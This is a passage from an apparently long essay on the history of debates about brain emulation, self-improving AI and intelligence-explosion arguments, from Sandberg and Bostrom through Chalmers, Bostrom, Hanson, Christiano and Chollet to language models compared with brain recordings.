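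The figure for level 5 comes from 10^15 segments, 1,000 operations per segment at each step, and 10,000 steps a second. The years refer only to processing power. The earlier year in each pair is extrapolated from supercomputers and the later one from ordinary computers. A billion-dollar project would bring them forward by 11 to 19 years. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough.

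Brain emulation may not work. It assumes that at some practical level of detail, the finer details stop mattering, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict the light from a laser without following its individual atoms, but they cannot predict a turbulent fluid without following its small eddies. If brains are like turbulence, no emulation will work at any practical level of detail.

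### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's timetable in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch.

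Allen and Greaves's best-known point, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, is that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to understand it and the more complicated their theories become. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors, but evolution and experience have refined each circuit in the brain individually. The closer neuroscientists look, the more variation they find, so progress slows down just where Kurzweil needs it to speed up. One of Kling's readers objected that the world also looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Such simplifications do happen, but nobody can predict when the next one will come.

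Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking. His main answer was that Allen had confused the detail of the brain with its design. He argued that modeling a pancreas doesn't require reproducing every structure inside every cell, and that much of the brain repeats the same patterns.

Kurzweil also argued from the size of the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or some 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain's design cannot need the trillions of lines of code that some people had supposed. The biologist PZ Myers had already rejected this argument in an exchange the year before. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that the genome is only a seed, and that the interactions of a developing body keep adding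 information to it.

Kurzweil was right that a short recipe can produce a very complicated brain, and he said explicitly that he was not proposing to decode the brain from its genome. But a short recipe can be extremely hard to recover from its result. A few lines of code can generate the digits of pi indefinitely, but a person who saw only the digits from the millionth onwards would struggle to work out the code.

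The complexity brake is a weaker argument against copying the brain, because a scan can record a circuit's peculiarities without anyone explaining them, provided that the circuits consist of a manageable number of kinds of parts. It is also a weak argument against building an equivalent from scratch, which Allen and Greaves ruled out for a different reason. They claimed, in a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, that nobody can create the necessary software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. Systems that learn have since made that claim look doubtful.

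### Neuroscience on a microchip

Neuroscientists can't check a theory of the brain against a known correct answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the field's standard methods on something engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. The Visual6502 team had already stripped the casing off such a chip, photographed the silicon and reconstructed every connection. Jonas and Kording used this reconstruction to simulate the chip starting up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the activity as if they had recorded it from an animal's brain.

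They first analyzed the wiring with software that sorts neurons by their connections. The software divided the transistors into several types, some of which matched real roles such as storing data. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups fell far short of explaining how the chip works.

Then they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and the games use them differently. A researcher who knew only the results of the experiment might wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

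Recordings of activity were just as misleading. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the examples shown directly helped set it. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms much like a real brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between areas found some real connections and missed others. Another method, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns, did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory.

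None of this revealed that a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next, as any student of electrical engineering learns. Jonas and Kording had perfect data, so more data would not have helped. They acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, that they only watched the games start up, and that tasks which isolate a single kind of computation might have taught them more. Still, in most respects the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain.

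The study is bad news for Kurzweil's approach and fairly good news for Moravec's. The copy of the chip could run the games without the analysis. But the people who built the copy knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, and nobody knows this for most neurons, which come in hundreds of types in the human brain.

### From the worm to the mouse

The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, shows how much this gap matters. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and about ten complete diagrams of individual worms now exist. If wiring were enough, someone would probably have emulated the worm long ago. Current models still fall well short of a whole worm, though according to Zanichelli and colleagues they link its neurons to a simulated body and surroundings and reproduce some basic behaviours.

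Electron microscopes show where neurons connect, but very little about which chemicals pass between them or how strongly each connection acts. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares scanning a brain to reading the weights of an artificial neural network, which are useless to anyone who doesn't know what the network does with them. Researchers can try to learn how a brain uses its connections by recording living neurons, but they have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, so there is no complete record of brain activity to check an emulation against.

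The fruit fly has provided better evidence of what researchers can learn from a brain's wiring. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts how the FlyWire Consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues built a model that includes every neuron in highly simplified form. It ignores differences in cell shape and much of the brain's chemistry, yet it can predict which neurons respond to a sensation and identify pathways for feeding and grooming. Another group's model of the fly's visual system matched recordings from dozens of experiments. A wiring diagram therefore holds a lot of information about function, at least for circuits that do a fairly specific job.

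The mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. The MICrONS project has mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. The sample contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its about 16,000 neurons.

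Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm diagram cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, partly because AI now does much of the tracing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 by 2030 and gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for a whole mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one. Storing the images of a mouse brain would take about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain more than two thousand times as much.

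Computing power is no longer the main problem. Researchers have run simplified simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but they had no human wiring diagram to use. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one modern AI chip could do the arithmetic needed to simulate a mouse brain, but it has too little memory to hold the model. Recording neural activity is much harder. Microscopes can follow about a million neurons in a living mouse, around 1 percent of its brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from ever recording the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how the brain's structure determines its function in small animals, where researchers could measure both, and then applying those rules to mammals.

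That could take a long time, especially as they estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay that accompanied the report, suggests that the first emulations of a fly or a fish larva could arrive within years, but that emulating mice and humans would require enormous investment. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

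### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems appeared to be ahead of these forecasts. A co-founder released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, next to a display of its brain activity. Its chief executive then announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said its emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

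Eon's own technical account, which Preserving Hope examines, describes a more modest project, in which the company connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then translates the activity of a small set of neurons, which Eon chose by hand, into commands such as "go forward", "turn left" or "groom". Separate controllers that can already produce walking and grooming movements move the body.

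Eon's fly lacks the nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons in a real fly turn such commands into leg movements. The company acknowledged that it had chosen some of the links between brain and body rather arbitrarily, and that the visual activity it showed was "somewhat decorative". Preserving Hope points out that a short script telling the fly to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk could have produced much the same video.

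The brain model may still be doing something realistic, but viewers can't tell from the video. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advised Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Connecting a model based on a complete brain to a body was useful engineering, but the result was a simulation with some realistic parts by the definition in the 2008 roadmap.

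### What AI took from the brain

AI advanced much faster than emulation and borrowed only some ideas from neuroscience. The clearest example is the artificial neuron, which descends from the idealised neurons of McCulloch and Pitts. It is far simpler than a real neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs a simple function of the total.

Neural networks for image recognition are based partly on the visual cortex. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to a similar edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima imitated this arrangement in a neural network in 1980, and Yann LeCun developed it into networks that read handwritten digits. These networks use convolution, applying the same small filter at every position in the image. This departs from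 biology, because the brain has no known way to copy the strength of a connection from one place to another.

Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychologists' studies of how animals respond to reward. Neuroscience later borrowed from it. In the 1990s researchers found that dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys signal the difference between the reward the animal expected and the reward it got. Reinforcement learning algorithms already used a similar signal, and Samuel's checkers program had used a simpler form of it.

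Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all of these networks, came from calculus. It starts with the error in a network's output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that real neurons would have to send signals backwards along their fibres to learn this way. Some neuroscientists are still looking for ways the brain might approximate backpropagation.

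The transformer, the design behind most large language models, draws even less on the brain. Its central mechanism, called "attention", calculates how much the other fragments of a text should count for each fragment. Its designers did not copy this mechanism from a brain circuit. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation, and one of its main advantages was that it could process all the fragments of a training text at once, which suits modern chips. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* quotes the view that language models are brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

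Current AI is therefore closest to the option of building an equivalent from scratch, with a few good hints from biology. Its makers reverse-engineered very little of the brain, though their models learn from text that brains produced.

### Why a copy is not a better design

A faithful emulation of a good researcher would be human-level AI by most definitions, and nobody would have designed its intelligence. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* calls such copies "copyable human capital". Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run at close to the speed of a living brain, so running them much faster would probably require better hardware.

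Running an emulation faster helps with problems that the original person could have solved with more time, but not with ideas that the person could never have grasped. Getting past that limit would require changes that make the emulation more intelligent, and nobody learns which changes those are by copying a brain. For this reason, the philosopher David Chalmers doubted that emulation, unlike some other methods, could easily be extended past the human level.

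Researchers could try random changes and keep the ones that helped, as in Ashby's scheme. An emulation would suit this method because they could save a copy before each change and restore it if something went wrong. They would still need a test for better thinking, and most random changes to a working brain would do harm, which is an ethical problem if the emulation can suffer.

Researchers could also study the emulation, with complete access to every part. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip, but that was not enough to learn how it worked. Perhaps a thousand emulated neuroscientists would come up with better methods. If they then designed a mind superior to their own, people would have reached superintelligence by bootstrapping from a brain they had copied without understanding it.

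## 2001 to 2024: Arguments over whether self-improvement would compound

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to start bootstrapping from a program that people could write, rather than from anything as complicated as a brain. He called such a program a seed AI and set out a design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). He dates the term to 1998 in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded in 2000 under another name. In an early mailing-list message, he defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It would redesign itself, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to invent much faster ways of building things.

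According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a program that rewrites itself could start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds, without human help. If that worked, people would only have to design the initial program.

But the seed may need a lot of intelligence before its rewrites are any good. EURISKO could rewrite its own heuristics, yet it still depended on Lenat. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted the parts of the system to work first in isolation and then together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, with people planning every step beforehand. In a February 2002 message, he guessed that general intelligence would take 80 percent of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10 percent, and making it "Friendly", or benevolent, the other 10. By that estimate, people would have to solve most of the original problem before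 the seed could take over.

Reaching the human level might not be enough either. J. S. Hall, another writer on self-improving AI, argues that if people can eventually create an AI equal to themselves, that AI could create another at the same level, but it does not follow that either people or the AI could improve themselves without limit. Von Neumann's argument left the same gap, since a machine can avoid decline without improving.

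### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the idea of a self-rewriting program an exact form. His machine, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel, may change any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the change is worth making. It works as follows:

1. People write a starting program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher.
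2. They define the goal as a utility function, a formula for how well the machine can expect to do from now on. A typical choice is the expected sum of all future rewards, u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)], where r is the reward at each step and T is the end of the machine's life.
3. They supply axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the utility function, whatever they know about the environment, and the starting program itself.
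4. While the first part gets on with its work, the searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that u is higher if the machine makes the rewrite now than if it keeps its present program and goes on searching.
5. When the searcher finds such a pair, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace anything in the software, including the searcher.

The comparison in step 4 guards against accepting a small improvement and missing a much better one. The option to go on searching includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting for another rewrite is worse. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available choice, given the utility function and assuming that the axioms are consistent.

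Finding the proofs is the hard part. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, gives longer programs a smaller share of the time, then doubles the total time and starts again. Schmidhuber shows that this takes at most a constant factor longer than going straight to the fastest suitable program. But the factor can be enormous. If the fastest suitable program has 20 instructions, each drawn from a set of 50, the factor is about 50^20, or 10^34. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof.

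Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help, because it cannot prove that they would. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. People improve software all the time without proving anything, which makes it hard to accept Schmidhuber's defense that humans cannot do much without a proof either. AI researchers, for example, adopt a new training method because it did better on a small model. To prove that it will help, they would need axioms about how the method will perform on the data and problems that the system meets later. Nobody has a useful set of these, even though Schmidhuber allows axioms that only give probabilities. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program, also rewrites itself but relies on tests instead of proofs.

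### Trusting an equal

Proof is an even harder standard to meet when a machine's successor will also modify itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, using idealised agents that build others much like themselves, in a pattern that repeats like floor tiles.

Suppose that a parent acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The parent cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, and there would be little point in building a cleverer successor if it could. It has to argue in general terms:

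1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Everything the successor does will therefore be safe.

The parent cannot prove the second line, even though it looks harmless. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. A system of axioms that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement. Likewise, if the parent could prove the second line for every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

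The parent can still approve a successor that relies on weaker axioms, but each later successor would have to rely on even weaker ones. This is much like the decline von Neumann worried about, except that logical strength is lost instead of complexity. A participant in the forum exchange *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* stresses that the parent's inability to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does is separate from the familiar complaint that some safe changes have no proof.

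The obstacle applies to agents that demand certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that agents who reason with probabilities escape it, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. The paper sketches some results of that kind. A company can train a new model without proving anything about it, so Löb's theorem does not stop AI from improving AI, though it makes it harder to guarantee that a long chain of successors will keep the goals of the first.

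### Chalmers's argument

Even if a machine can improve itself, the improvements may not amount to much. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's argument into parts to find out where it might fail:

1. There will be human-level AI, meaning AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person. Chalmers calls this AI+.
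3. If there is AI+, there will soon be superintelligence, which he sets at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also excludes "defeaters", such as a war that destroys the necessary technology or a decision not to build the machines. For the first step, he argues that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same faster.

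Chalmers argues that the step to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than any human, depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but he observes that better sex does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks much more extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

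Chalmers finds it implausible that people can create intelligence up to their own level and no further, as an opponent might argue. That limit would be a strange coincidence for a method that has nothing to do with people, but a system that learns by imitating people could naturally get stuck at the human level.

The step from AI+ to superintelligence needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that if one designer is more intelligent than another by some percentage, the best machine it can design will be more intelligent than the other's best by at least the same percentage. If people have an intelligence of 1 and can design a machine at 1.1, the thesis implies that this machine can design one at 1.21 or higher. After n generations the level is at least 1.1^n, which passes 100 times the human level in generation 49.

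If the thesis is false, the gains may shrink, as in Chalmers's example of 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. The table compares this example with steady gains and with gains that shrink more slowly, all starting from a level of 1.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 | After 50 | After 100 | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | 117 | 13,781 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the number of the generation) | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 | None |
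| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (half the previous gain) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | About 1.21 |

In the bottom row, the gains add up to 20 percent and compounding adds only a little more, so the machines never pass 1.22. In the middle row, the gains also shrink every generation, but their sum has no limit, so the level has no limit either, although it takes more than 600 generations to double. Diminishing returns therefore do not show that there is a ceiling, but growth without a ceiling may still be too slow for people to notice an explosion.

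Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and then run on them. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but he thinks those limits are far above the human level. He adds that a modest gain in intelligence with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

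Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what gets designed. He suggests that Turing's abilities were not so far from the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability and establishes little about intelligence.

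Thorstad is right that the example is weak. Chalmers has a better answer to the point about intelligence, because his argument doesn't need the concept. It needs only an ability, such as programming, that makes its possessor better at building systems with that same ability. Better programmers might write programs that are better at programming. Other abilities might improve along with programming, but Chalmers admits that an explosion in programming ability might leave scientific or social problems largely untouched.

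He also concedes that the argument depends on the scale. The top row of the table looks explosive, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one step. A claim that intelligence explodes therefore requires a meaningful unit, such as the time needed to complete a piece of research.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question in terms of rates:

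rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Later the system supplies more and more of it, so the effort grows with the system's intelligence, which Bostrom writes as I.

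Suppose for simplicity that the system does all the work and that its effort equals I. How I changes then depends entirely on recalcitrance. In the table, I starts at 1 and the units of time are arbitrary.

| Recalcitrance | Rate of change | Kind of growth | Level at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | I² | Hyperbolic | Infinite since time 1 |
| Stays at 1 | I | Exponential | 22,026 |
| Rises as √I | √I | Quadratic | 36 |
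| Rises as I | 1 | Linear | 11 |

Self-improvement takes place in every row. In the last row, a machine uses its growing intelligence to improve itself, but it improves at a constant rate because the problems get harder exactly as fast as it gets better at solving them. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

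Bostrom thought that a fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days, or a moderate one, lasting months or years, was more likely than a slow one of decades or centuries, in the terms that *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's discussion of the book, summarises. One of his models resembles the top row. He supposes that a roughly constant human effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. Exponential growth from constant effort means that recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Now let the system begin to contribute, starting with as much effort as all the people together and adding more as its intelligence grows. If I is 1 at that moment and c is the old growth rate, the rate of change becomes

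cI(1 + I).

Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. The infinite result only means that the model no longer applies at that point, but even a thousandfold increase would be dramatic.

Thorstad rejects both assumptions about the past. Effort was not constant, since chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors by employing many more researchers. He also does not believe that intelligence kept pace with the hardware, because the transistor count of the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If more effort yielded smaller gains in intelligence than assumed, recalcitrance was rising, and Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

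Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. An AI that had learned from a small collection of texts could read a whole library, for example, or run on more computers. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* objected that these extra resources would probably already be in use by then, and that each can give only a single boost. Bostrom also thought one clever insight might be all that was missing. Thorstad replies that this is possible but that Bostrom gave no evidence for it.

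### Fishing in a pond

Thorstad argues more generally that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find whoever did the research. Small declines in the return on research would add up over many rounds of self-improvement. He also expects bottlenecks and shortages of energy, money and materials.

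The pond analogy leaves out that each idea found helps to make better researchers. Bostrom's equation allows for this, since both the effort and the difficulty can rise. Growth can accelerate while ideas get harder to find, as long as the difficulty rises more slowly than the effort. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect rising difficulty, but he would also need to show that it rises fast enough to prevent this acceleration. Economists have since tried to measure the two rates.

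Thorstad comes closer to showing this with evidence on performance. Over several decades, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and some other tasks. But these scales have the same problem as Chalmers's scale of intelligence. On the Elo scale used in chess, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad fairly invites his opponents to propose a better measure, but his evidence cannot settle the matter without one.

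His warning against extending curves is harder to dismiss. World population grew faster than exponentially for part of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. An AI system could likewise go through a short period of self-sustaining acceleration, then slow down well before becoming a superintelligence.

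### One machine or a whole economy

Yudkowsky had already defended a sudden takeoff in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, in a long series of blog posts that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a sound effect for the takeoff. Hanson thought the world economy had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and that machine intelligence might one day make it double in weeks or months. But he disagreed that a single AI project could race ahead of everyone else.

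Yudkowsky argued that all earlier progress had come from brains whose basic design stayed the same. People could improve their tools, knowledge and institutions, but not their brains. An AI able to rewrite itself would remove that restriction. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to language, science and cities. A small team might therefore find the right design and see its system go from unimportant to dominant very quickly.

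Hanson replied that growth usually comes from many small innovations in different places. No firm or city gets very far ahead, because it buys most of what it needs from others and its own ideas leak out. Like Lenat, he concluded from EURISKO that a large stock of knowledge matters more than a clever design, and no small team could build up such a stock alone. Yudkowsky answered that AI systems might be unable to share what they know, because a piece of one mind may be useless in another with a different design.

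The history of language models supports Hanson on the spread of ideas. OpenAI was building its own models on Google's transformer by the year after Google published it. That does not rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, since a company could keep its later discoveries secret, and an AI that made discoveries quickly enough might stay ahead even if they leaked. The dispute is about whether a leading project can make discoveries faster than its rivals can copy them. Both men expected AI to help improve AI, so the debate had little bearing on whether the gains would compound somewhere.

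Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, went further than Hanson. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI technology could improve itself without any single program having to understand or rewrite its own code. Developing AI consists of many tasks, such as preparing data and designing, training and testing models. Companies can automate these one at a time with separate services built for limited jobs. As the services improve, they speed up the development of the next ones, including services that develop other services.

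This would still count as recursive self-improvement under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he uses the term for any case from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including AI that builds a completely new system. If Drexler is right, people might never build a seed, and it could be impossible to say which machine designed the first superintelligence. The usual objection is that customers will pay for a single agent that can carry out a long project without anyone having to connect the services. Drexler argued that AI development could become fully automatic without such agents, not that they were impossible.

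### A gradual start

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, expected the gains to compound but not to begin suddenly. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone built an AI that was excellent at improving AI, somebody would build one that was mediocre at it, because a worse version of almost anything is easier to make. The mediocre one would speed up research a little, a better one would speed it up more, and the world would change a great deal before a superintelligence arrived.

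Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this is much faster than growth at 3 percent a year, which takes about 23 years to double the economy.

Yudkowsky's example of human evolution is an obvious objection, since humans developed spaceflight and chimpanzees have nothing close to it. Christiano replied that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not for producing technology, so abilities useful for science could go undeveloped until they happened to come together. AI developers work directly on abilities that people will pay for, so they are less likely to miss a huge improvement. This argument is persuasive for improvements that developers know how to look for, but a design that does nothing useful until all its parts are in place could still surprise them.

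Simple arithmetic shows why people can agree with Christiano and still expect progress to speed up sharply. Suppose that research consists of many equal tasks done one after another, and that AI does some of them instantly. If AI does half the tasks, research goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Thorstad uses the 90 percent case to show that a few tasks that resist automation can hold up the whole process. The same arithmetic also implies that automating each remaining task adds more speed than automating the one before. Steady progress in automation could therefore have small effects for a long time and very large ones near the end, without any sudden discovery.

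### Chollet and the environment

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, thought the idea of a self-improving machine rested on a mistaken view of intelligence. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) starts from the claim, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself. In Chollet's view, civilisation may eventually design one, with the help of books, computers and the work of billions of people. He thought such an AI would be another contributor to civilisation, no more able than one person to design an intelligence greater than itself.

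Chollet argued that intelligence is always tied to a particular body, upbringing and set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Improving the brain alone would therefore be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. He added that science already builds on its own results, yet advances at a roughly constant pace because new bottlenecks keep appearing.

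Yudkowsky's reply to the theorem is convincing. Most possible problems have no pattern at all, but the real world is full of patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. Take a coin with an unknown bias that has come up heads M times and tails N times. A rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next flip is heads. The rule can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73 percent. A person is more general still, and can notice a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't detect. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than a person.

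He also asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees, who have bodies and environments too. In response to the claim that brains were never a serious bottleneck in AI research, he imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster. The figure is invented, but it is hard to believe that progress would not speed up at all.

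Chollet's argument about science is stronger. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames how human institutions work and expects a unified machine to do better, but in his reply he does little more than assert this. He is right that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks, but it did so with a growing population and growing investment, which would be outside inputs for a machine that improves itself.

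Yudkowsky's best example against Chollet is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned its own features. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no individual could have worked it all out alone. The program surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. So one system can overtake what a civilisation knows about a subject, at least when it can practise as often as needed and the rules give every game a definite result. An AI researcher has neither advantage to the same degree, since a large training run can take months and people may still disagree about whether the new model is better.

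## 2016 to 2026: Systems that learn from people and then surpass them

AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games, whereas language models start with trillions of words of human text. Their training may therefore amount to reverse-engineering the human mind from its output. Learning from human text may also limit them to the level of the people who wrote it.

### Predicting what people write

A program can predict text better by modelling whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that breaks off just as the detective is about to name the murderer. Guessing the name depends far more on following the clues and alibis, and on some idea of how novelists mislead their readers, than on knowing which words usually follow which. Training a program to predict text could therefore produce something like the author's reasoning.

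Brain recordings offer some support. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with the brain activity of people reading or hearing sentences. They fitted a formula to predict brain responses from each model's internal values, then tested it on sentences they hadn't used for the fitting. On some of the recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that wasn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better.

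The match between language models and brain recordings may be much weaker than it looks. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). Recordings made close together in time resemble each other, and the usual test split neighbouring recordings between the fitting set and the test set. Under that test, a crude feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

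In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained a language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own specialised models in nearly every experiment. It evidently did so without having a humanlike memory. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven.

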